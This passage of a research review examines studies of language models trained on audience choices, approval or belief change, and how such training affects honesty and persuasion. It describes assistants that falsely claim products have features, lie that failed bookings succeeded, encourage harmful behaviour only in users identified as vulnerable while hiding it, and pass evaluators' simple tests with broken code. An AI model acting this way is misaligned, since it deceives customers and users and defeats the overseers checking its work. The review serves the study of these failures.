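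With the new audience, the trained models again won more often, by similar or larger margins on average, but the harms increased less consistently. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased for both models under both methods. On average, unsupported numbers in campaign speeches didn't increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou acknowledge that the strength of the effect depends on the probe and the audience. The best evidence for the sales claim comes from this repetition, in which Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback and was higher in all three runs.

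The probes are fairly crude. The sales probe tests whether a text recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would count as unfair or deceptive business practice. Taken literally, that doesn't cover a pitch that makes up what a product is made of, so GPT-4o may have missed many such pitches. The disinformation probes test only whether a text adds numbers that its source lacks. They catch the wrong death toll in Quetta but miss an invented quotation, and they could flag a harmless "3 reasons to watch". The populism probe provides little evidence about honesty, because populist language needn't mislead anyone.

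The researchers checked each probe by hand on ten faulty and ten sound examples. The sales probe found eight of the faulty pitches and didn't flag any of the sound ones, which is encouraging but not enough when faults are this rare. If 1% of pitches were misleading, and the probe caught 80% of them but also flagged 1% of the honest ones, more than half of its flags would be wrong. A constant rate of such errors wouldn't create an increase, but the probe might well wrongly flag more pitches if their style became more enthusiastic.

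There is little published criticism. An October 2025 Language Log post, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, is mostly about the origin of the name. A commenter there complained about the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6%, and the variation between runs supports that complaint. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

### The audience's preference or the fine-tuning itself

Even a real increase wouldn't show that the audience's choices caused it. El and Zou compared base models with models fine-tuned on winning drafts, and fine-tuning can change a model whatever the drafts contain. For example, it might make the model less likely to follow the instruction to stay true to the description.

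Misleading pitches can't account for much of the trained models' success. With text feedback, Llama's share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each extra one had turned a 50% chance of winning into a certain win, together they would have added less than 0.2 points to an excess win rate of 5.9 points. Nearly all of the gain must come from something else, such as livelier wording. The invented claims are at most a side effect, and a developer might be able to remove them without losing many sales.

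Picking one draft from each pair can at most double the share of drafts with a given fault, and only if the faulty draft always beats a sound one. Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers on social media started at 1.66%, so at most about 3.3% of the winning drafts could contain them. After training, the rates were 3.97% and 4.79%. The measured starting rate may have been too low, as the 2.70% from the second set of experiments suggests. Otherwise, the training did more than pass on the audience's choices. The model may, for instance, have learned a general preference for specific-sounding detail and taken it further than the examples did.

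Two controls would help to show whether fine-tuning itself or the audience's preference made the model more misleading. The researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on a randomly chosen draft from each pair and another on the losing draft. If all the copies became equally misleading, the cause would be fine-tuning itself. If the copy trained on winners became the most misleading and the copy trained on losers the least, the cause would be the audience's preference. These controls would take little computing time, because each training run took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

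Counting the misleading drafts among the winners and losers in the existing training pairs would take even less work. At the measured base rates, about 18 of Qwen's 1,024 sales pairs and 46 of Llama's would contain exactly one misleading draft. The shoppers' choices could teach the models about misrepresentation in sales only through those pairs.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies a customer service model under pressure to protect the company's money when customers are owed something, such as a refund to their card. The researchers first check that the model knows what the customer is owed, so a false denial can't be an honest mistake. They then train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding some for the outcome the company prefers and others for the one the customer is owed.

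Rewarding the company's outcome hardly changed how often the model lied under pressure. The rate went from 51% to 52% with fine-tuning on successful dialogues and to 50% with direct preference optimisation. Rewarding the customer's outcome with the same kind of fine-tuning cut it to 40%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the company got its way in only 10% of the original dialogues and the customer in 49%, so there were far fewer examples of the company succeeding to learn from.

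In the same study, the success rate of the model's lies in conversations without any business pressure rose from 41% to 77% after fine-tuning on dialogues selected for lying, and to 76% after fine-tuning on dialogues selected for *not* lying. The researchers therefore attribute the change to fine-tuning on these dialogues and not to the direction of the reward. Without the second figure, the first might have looked like proof that a bad reward corrupts a model. El and Zou's design has no comparison that could separate these two explanations.

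Competition may also distort claims before any training. *Toolflation* (2026) had language models act as sellers of software tools in a simulated marketplace and rewrite their own product descriptions. The sellers were asked only to compete. With every model tested, their claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, the claims became so inflated that buyers chose by position in the list. An instruction to compete can therefore produce some of the behaviour that people might attribute to a reward for being chosen.

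### Training on measured changes of opinion

Dalmiere and colleagues trained on measured changes in opinion rather than choices. Their preference stage added an insignificant 0.03 standard deviations to the 0.30 gained from training on examples.

The preference pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Each argument's score was the difference between the two ratings. Two arguments for the same claim became a pair if their scores differed by more than two points, and the higher-scoring argument was the winner.

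If each score comes from a single reader, as the description suggests, these pairs are noisy. A weak argument can beat a strong one because its reader was easily swayed, or because the strong argument's reader already agreed with it and could not shift much further. Averaging several readers' ratings for each argument would have reduced this noise.

Other features of the experiment limit what the null result shows. The pairs reused arguments from the dataset that the model had already studied as examples, so it may have had little left to learn from the preference stage. The researchers also chose among training settings using another language model's judgments of whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive. With about 175 people in each group, the data are compatible with an added effect of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations, which is most of the effect of the example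 stage. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they haven't shown the effect to be zero.

Another result also suggests caution about the measurements. GPT-4's arguments, tailored to each reader, changed opinions no more than a single neutral sentence did, although the researchers cite earlier work in which tailoring made GPT-4 much more persuasive.

These results conflict less with El and Zou's than they seem to. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate winning drafts and leaves out the losing ones, so it is also a form of training on examples. In both studies, imitating persuasive text made a model more successful. Dalmiere and colleagues then tested a method that contrasts winning drafts with losing ones, which El and Zou leave to future work.

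Dalmiere and colleagues didn't check whether the arguments were accurate, so their experiment doesn't show whether greater persuasiveness came with less honesty. They also started from a model without its safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how an ordinary assistant would behave. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked accuracy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

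### Rewards from real clicks and sales

Researchers trained models on audience reactions before today's chatbots existed. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) rewarded a headline-writing model for resembling online headlines that had attracted many comments. Maximizing this reward produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines, so they balanced it with training to imitate written text. People judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational. The reward measured sensationalism, not accuracy, so it did not encourage the model to keep headlines faithful to their articles.

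Advertisers now train models on actual clicks. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the goal as the click-through rate of the model's advertisement minus that of the existing advertisement for the same item, written by a merchant or the platform. The formula includes no penalty for false claims about, for example, what the item is made of. *RELATE* (2026) describes a system that builds a company's business constraints into the reward, whereas companies used to rely on filters or hand-written rules. Such a reward could include accuracy, but only if the company makes it one of the constraints.

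The largest experiment with real customers comes from a company that sells the product it tested. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent based on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The company first trained Javo on real commercial conversations, then on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred message was followed by progress, such as a booking, and the rejected one by the customer stalling or leaving. The company used another 34,000 examples to train the agent not to offer unauthorised discounts or make claims that the shop's catalogue doesn't support.

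Between May and September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to another condition, such as no agent. Among visitors who chatted with an agent, those who got Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a serious lead than those who got the GPT-5.2 agent. Auditors who didn't know which agent they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's.

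So a model trained partly on customers' choices can sell more while inventing less. But the result is weak evidence of what the choice reward would do alone, because the training also explicitly taught honesty, and both agents could look up the catalogue and had a filter that checked their prices, discounts and policy statements.

Tannenbaum also tested versions of Javo with parts of the training left out, though only on benchmarks and not on the websites:

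| Version | Score for selling to simulated customers (0–10) | Success on retail tasks with store policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained on conversations only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without the honesty examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

Adding the preference pairs made the agent better at selling but seemingly much worse at handling tasks within a store's rules. Adding the honesty examples more than reversed that loss and lowered the selling score by only 0.12 points. This comparison is close to the control that El and Zou's study lacks, because it separates the preference stage from the earlier fine-tuning. But the retail benchmark measures whether an agent follows policy and completes tasks, not whether it tells the truth, and Tannenbaum gives no rate of unsupported claims for the version without the honesty examples.

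Tannenbaum is the company's founder and the study's only author, and reports no independent statistical review or registration. The websites agreed to take part, and many came through Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. Outside researchers could learn a lot by running the version without the honesty examples on the same simulated customers and checking each of its claims against the catalogue.

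## Experiments that train models on user approval

*Machine Bullshit* gives some of the most direct evidence that rewarding a model for users' approval can teach it to mislead them. It tests shopping assistants that several of its authors trained for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

### A shop where only the assistant knows the products

In the simulated shop, a customer chooses among three products of one type, such as vacuum cleaners, and needs one feature, such as a HEPA filter for fine dust. She sees only the prices, while the assistant has a fact sheet that lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer asks about the feature, then buys one of the products or leaves without buying.

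During training, feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta that played the customers, and not from people. It compared two conversations and picked the one with the better service before it was shown whether the product had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train two smaller assistants, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

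They also scored how well each customer's decision served her. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid. If vacuum cleaners with HEPA filters cost $302 and $363, buying the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.83.

After reinforcement learning, the Llama 2 assistant's customers gave an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But their decisions scored −0.71 on average. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Direct preference optimisation had a similar but milder effect, with an average rating of 0.95 and an average score of −0.51.

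The trained assistants also misled real people. In an online study, 100 participants shopped with prewritten answers from a Llama 3 assistant trained this way. They rated the service 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding, but 2.65 after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate was 64%. The study had no group that used the untrained assistant, so it can't show how much of the problem came from training.

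### More claims, less information

*Machine Bullshit* used three versions of the fact sheet for the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios. One version confirmed that the product had the feature the customer needed, one ruled it out and one left it unspecified. The study used the cheapest product because customers are happiest to hear that it has what they need, so a false "yes" earns the most approval. The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

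| What the fact sheet says about the feature | Llama 3 before training | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before training | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The owner's notes don't mention the phone case's material, so it belongs in the "not specified" row. The Llama 3 assistant initially claimed that products had unspecified features in about a fifth of its answers, and by the end it did so in more than four-fifths. When, according to the sheet, the product lacked the feature, the share of answers that said so fell from 61.9% to 25.8%.

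Training also made a "yes" from the Llama 3 assistant almost uninformative. Assuming the three versions of the fact sheet are equally common, the sheet supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. For an assistant that always said yes, the figure would be 33%. This result is close to what the theory of cheap talk predicts when a seller gains from any claim, but the theory also predicts that buyers will stop listening, and these customers kept buying.

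Ordinary pressure is enough to produce this increase from 20.9% to 84.5%, which multiplies the odds of a positive claim by about 21. Under the formula for ideal training, a 60% preference for conversations with the claim would produce it at β = 7.5, and a 90% preference at β = 1.4.

These rates come from situations that the researchers designed to reward a false "yes", so they don't show how often the assistant would mislead customers in an ordinary shop.

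### Whether the assistant still represents the truth

An assistant might also make more false claims because training had damaged its ability to read the fact sheet. To test this, the researchers asked each assistant separately whether the product had the feature, yes or no, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then compared these beliefs with what the assistant told customers, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

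BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the assistant's beliefs and its claims. The average belief is μ₁ when the assistant claims the feature and μ₀ when it denies the feature. The standard deviation of the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of answers that claim the feature. An index near 0 means the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on them.

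Suppose an assistant gives four phone cases a 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% chance of being silicone. Its index depends on what it tells customers about each:

| Answers to "Is it silicone?" | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The assistant in the bottom row is wrong about every case, but its index is almost zero because its answers still depend on the truth. The index measures indifference to truth, not dishonesty, so the sign of the correlation is needed to tell a liar from an honest assistant. An assistant that answers yes all four times clearly ignores its beliefs, but its index is undefined because there are no denials to average.

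Training raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. The trained assistants often claimed a feature even when they gave it a low probability when asked separately. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model is more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

That seems right for features that the fact sheet rules out, where the answer is in front of the model. But the training used conversations, and the test of belief used a short quiz question. The quiz shows that the model can still retrieve the fact when asked directly, but doesn't establish that it does so while talking to a customer. The quiz also has no "not specified" option, so for unspecified features the "belief" is partly a forced guess.

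The paper also reports an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different set of scenarios. These numbers deserve less weight because they don't match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87. The researchers also used only scenarios in which the assistant was told about a flaw, so its beliefs may have varied too little for a correlation to mean much.

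### Paltering and the cost to customers

The researchers also used a language model to detect four kinds of misleading text in the shopping conversations. After training, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "might" and "some") by 26.8%.

In one example, a customer asks which vacuum cleaners have a HEPA filter and which of those is the cheapest. The fact sheet lists the filter for options A and C but does not specify whether option B, the cheapest at $268, has one. Before training, the assistant recommended option C at $302. After training, it recommended B as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement" and added that B was popular with customers. It did not mention that A and C are confirmed to have the filter. The paper classifies this answer as paltering (misleading with true statements), although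 the claim about B's popularity is made up.

To estimate the harm, the researchers related the score of each customer's decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, to the kinds of misleading text in the conversation. Holding the other three kinds constant, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, which made it the most harmful of the four. The drop associated with unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5, and empty rhetoric made no detectable difference.

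This is a correlation, and it may arise because the assistant misleads customers with true statements mostly when a product lacks the feature, in which case any purchase turns out badly. Even so, a developer who checked only for false statements would miss many of the conversations that went worst for customers.

The counts of paltering are weaker evidence than the table of claims. People who judged similar conversations hardly agreed on these categories, with an alpha of only 0.11 for paltering. They may have disagreed partly because they read only the customer's questions and the assistant's answers, and nobody can reliably spot a misleading omission without knowing what the assistant left out. In a second study, 89% to 96% of individual judgments agreed with the language model's verdicts, but people had read its reasoning first, which probably swayed them.

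The table of claims doesn't depend on these categories. A judge only has to decide whether the assistant said the product had the feature, and the researchers already know whether the sheet confirms it.

### Evaluators who had the evidence but little time

The shop's customers can't look anything up. An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), studied people who could check the evidence but had only a few minutes to do so. Its 7-billion-parameter models are now well out of date, but the study has two strengths that the shop experiments lack. People judged all the outputs in the main results, and the researchers also trained models on a better reward.

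One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

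The training rewards imitated this kind of judgment. For questions, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from users' comparisons of chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
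|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were barely more correct. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

Evaluators judging answers used their full three minutes with both the trained and untrained models, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. One of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. Yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the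 untrained model's program failed the first.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for choosing the correct answer or passing all the official tests. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' tendency to accept wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have caused most of the misleading effect. For the questions, though, the better reward did not depend on how well the model argued, and evaluators often marked its unconvincing arguments as "not sure", so some of the improvement may reflect weaker persuasion.

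These models may not have represented the truth in the way the shopping assistants did. A small model that argues for the wrong answer to a hard question may well have got the question wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model they trained themselves.

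### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns when only a few users reward pleasant falsehoods. A language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the researchers used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good training examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with each newly trained assistant.

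In one setting, an assistant tries to book a trip or a table, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users dislike hearing about errors. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

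The study's most important result comes from a setting in which users discuss problems such as gambling or drug use and the assistant sees notes about each user. The researchers described some users as gullible or overly dependent on the assistant, and had them reward replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The other users rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly.

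The assistant could identify vulnerable users without a label such as "gullible". In one version, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to use colour as its cue. In another, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It often guessed wrong, but it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

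Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. If an assistant misbehaves with only 2% of its users, a person who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the original model from the assistant trained with a group of users in which 2% were vulnerable.

The assistant's reasoning wasn't a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

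The researchers simulated all the users in this study and decided in advance what the vulnerable ones would reward. Real feedback is messier, and a model might not find a cue that identifies 2% of users so reliably. But a company that personalises advertisements often knows a lot about each customer. A model rewarded for approval could learn to promise silicone only to customers who seem unlikely to complain, and the shop owner would notice little wrong, even from an average accuracy score.

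### Whether the habit spreads

Training on one kind of conversation can change a model's behaviour in others. *Machine Bullshit* includes a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios in which 100 kinds of assistant discuss topics such as used cars and investment funds. On this benchmark, the trained Llama 3 assistant palters (misleads with true statements) 7.9% more and makes 9.4% more unverified claims. On political questions the increases are only about 4%, although its use of weasel words rises by 9.8%.

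Paltering seems to spread beyond the shop, but the increase on the benchmark is only about a seventh of the increase in the shop. Many of the benchmark's scenarios also involve recommending a product or service, so they are fairly close to the training setting.

*RLHS* trains a model only on shopping conversations, then tests it on general benchmarks, including one that requires recognising made-up answers. The model's accuracy on that benchmark fell from 57% to 50% on questions and from 58% to 51% on summaries, while its score on dialogue hardly changed. A copy trained on feedback that customers gave after learning about their purchases scored slightly higher on all three than the original model had before training. Training on shopping conversations therefore can't fully explain the decline, and the timing of the feedback probably matters. But recognising a made-up answer isn't the same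 as refraining from making one up, and most of the changes on the other benchmarks were small.

Williams and colleagues rewarded one assistant for advice that led users to try harmful things such as smoking or gambling, and it also learned to lie about failed bookings. Harmful behavior spread in this way between only some of their settings.

Evidence from ordinary preference data is harder to interpret. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public dataset of general preferences. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether models answer truthfully, fell by an average of 25%. Most of the decline came from the first stage of training, in which the models imitate preferred responses, rather than the later stage that uses comparisons between responses. The study did not include a model trained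 to imitate the rejected responses, so people's preferences may not be the cause.

### From answering questions to writing advertisements

In these experiments, models gain approval by misleading raters, who approve answers immediately and lack the facts or the time to check them. Customers can't see the fact sheet, evaluators can't read a long passage properly in three minutes, and travellers can't see that their booking has failed.

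In advertising, the person rating the copy is usually not the person it may mislead, so the experiments apply most directly when the rater knows as little as the shop's customers do. They apply much less to an owner who knows that her phone case is hard plastic and approves a draft calling it silicone because it will sell. Her approval would reward a lie that doesn't fool her, and none of these studies tests how often that happens.

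The customer in the simulated shop has asked a direct question and expects a straight answer, so leaving out a rival's better filter counts as paltering (misleading someone with true statements). In an advertisement, the same omission is normal. The figures for invented features should therefore apply to advertising better than the figures for omissions.

Newer research gives some reason to think that the reward matters more than the training method. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) examines deception in GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, including versions before and after preference training. It uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to *reduce* deception, which fits Wen and colleagues' result from rewarding correct answers. Belief misalignment matched people's ratings of deception best among the measures it compares.

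Other findings suggest that a bad reward isn't always necessary, or sufficient, to make a model mislead users. In *Machine Bullshit*, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 26% more unverified claims when instructed to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, with no further training. In the 2026 customer service study of conflicting incentives, rewarding the company's preferred outcome hardly changed how often the model lied.

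The models trained on approval in these studies have at most 27 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models might be better at pleasing a rater who can't check their claims, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 shows that scale alone doesn't prevent the problem. But the reward has less to amplify in a model that seldom invents features. Under the formula for ideal training, the pressure that raised the Llama 3 assistant's rate of inventing unspecified features from 20.9% to 84.5% would raise a rate of 1% to about 17%, and a rate of 0.1% to about 2%.

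## Experiments that measure belief change and factual accuracy together

Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model on changes in people's opinions, but they didn't check whether its arguments were true. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinion change and factual accuracy, on a much larger scale. Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, immigration and public sector strikes.

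Participants rated how much they agreed with a position, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation, usually about nine minutes long, with a model that argued for it. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. To check this method, two professional fact-checkers scored 198 of the messages, and their accuracy scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from the same persuading model, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method works on the other models' messages.

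### A reward for changing minds

Hackenburg and colleagues built a belief-change reward by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. For each reply, the persuading model used best-of-N selection: it wrote 12 drafts, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning, training open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning is similar, but simulated audiences chose its examples.

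The table shows how these and two other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open Llama models with reward-model selection | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open Llama models with supervised fine-tuning | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o released in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Large Llama model told to fabricate information, compared with the same model told to use facts | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

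Selection increased the Llama models' persuasive effect by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points. The effect of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

Keeping the highest-scoring of 12 replies lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so the reward model can't have had a strong tendency to score false replies above accurate ones. If it had, such strict selection would have made false replies far more common.

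Selection had a smaller effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, adding an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less variation to select from.

Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate without reliably making them more persuasive. They may have become more accurate because some of the conversations they imitated came from GPT-4o, a better-informed model. Training on persuasive text therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful.

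The biggest changes came from OpenAI's own training. The two releases of GPT-4o are supposedly the same size, but the later one was much more persuasive and much less accurate. Because outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between them, the comparison can't establish that preference feedback was responsible.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, were both less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

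But accuracy fell. When told to use facts, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Participants therefore read about twice as many true claims when the model was told to use facts (roughly 16, compared with at most 8), and over four times as many false ones (roughly 10, compared with at most 2).

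*How do AI models persuade?* is an account of the study by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work. It offers a possible explanation: as a model makes more claims, it may run out of well-supported facts and turn to weaker material. The institute presents this as a question for future research.

In the phone case example, the owner's notes support three honest claims. If the reward favours advertisements with ten claims, the model has to add seven that the notes don't support.

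Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations that should have been the most persuasive, then looked at their actual effect:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
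| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

This works out at about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and about seven in the most persuasive ones.

### Whether the falsehoods did the persuading

These figures may mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, in which case a belief-change reward would favour them directly. Alternatively, persuasion might come from the number of claims, with falsehoods as a by-product of making so many. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on two tests.

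In one test, researchers told a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, and the result is consistent with a gain of at most about 0.3 points. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so the comparison provides little evidence about how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest model would be.

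The other test compared all the conditions in the study and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. So if two sets of conversations average 20 claims each, and one averages two false claims while the other averages six, the second set shouldn't be more persuasive.

This is decent evidence that false claims don't persuade better than true ones, but it doesn't show that they persuade worse. If only the total number of claims matters, a twenty-first claim adds about 0.30 points whether it is true or invented. A belief-change reward would then score the two alike, and which one the model used would depend on whether it had any true facts left. In *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter article about the study, Stafford remarks that this sounds a lot like the formal definition of bullshit, since the model chooses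 its words for their effect, regardless of whether they are true.

This is another case of the covariance that Shapira and colleagues describe, because drafts packed with claims score well and also contain more errors.

If the by-product explanation is right, a developer could make a persuasive model honest without losing much persuasiveness. At 0.30 points per claim, removing the seven or so inaccurate claims from one of the most persuasive conversations would reduce its 15.9 points by about 2. This is a rough estimate because it applies a correlation across instructions to individual claims.

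### Are people moved by evidence?

Stafford thinks the study is also good news about people. Language models persuade much as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and this works better for them than the techniques psychologists have recommended in recent decades. Tailoring the message to the participant added only 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think their results support the view that facts can change people's political opinions, even when those facts conflict with their loyalties.

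A pessimist would reply that participants had no practical way to tell real evidence from made-up claims during a conversation. They responded to statements presented as facts, like the debate-site workers who praised an unsourced death toll. Stafford acknowledges a similar worry, that rival campaigns could make up facts once the real ones run out, but he expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

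More recent studies partly support the idea that models persuade through volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

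Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. The models still led them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the lead disappeared. This is strong evidence that volume matters, though a 51-word reply has less room for explanation as well as for claims.

The same study found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so AI can influence people's actions as well as their ratings on a slider.

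Other evidence fits the volume account less well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that telling models to use information made some more persuasive and others less. In the second of its two experiments, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of participants to its side when told only to persuade, but 11.0% when told to use information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with the information instruction, and Gemini 3 did somewhat worse.

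Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Use of sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with changes of opinion, while calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest. This doesn't show that calls to action persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the person already seems to agree. Still, the result for sources and numbers is a reason to doubt that one rule about the number of claims holds for every model. The experiments covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants.

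### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political opinions make it hard to judge whether persuasion has left someone better informed. A person who comes to support a tax may have good reasons for it despite hearing several false claims. Conspiracy theories are an easier test because most of them are false.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory. The first three experiments had 2,724 participants, all with starting ratings between 25 and 75. An automated fact-check classified 91% of their theories as false and 2% as true.

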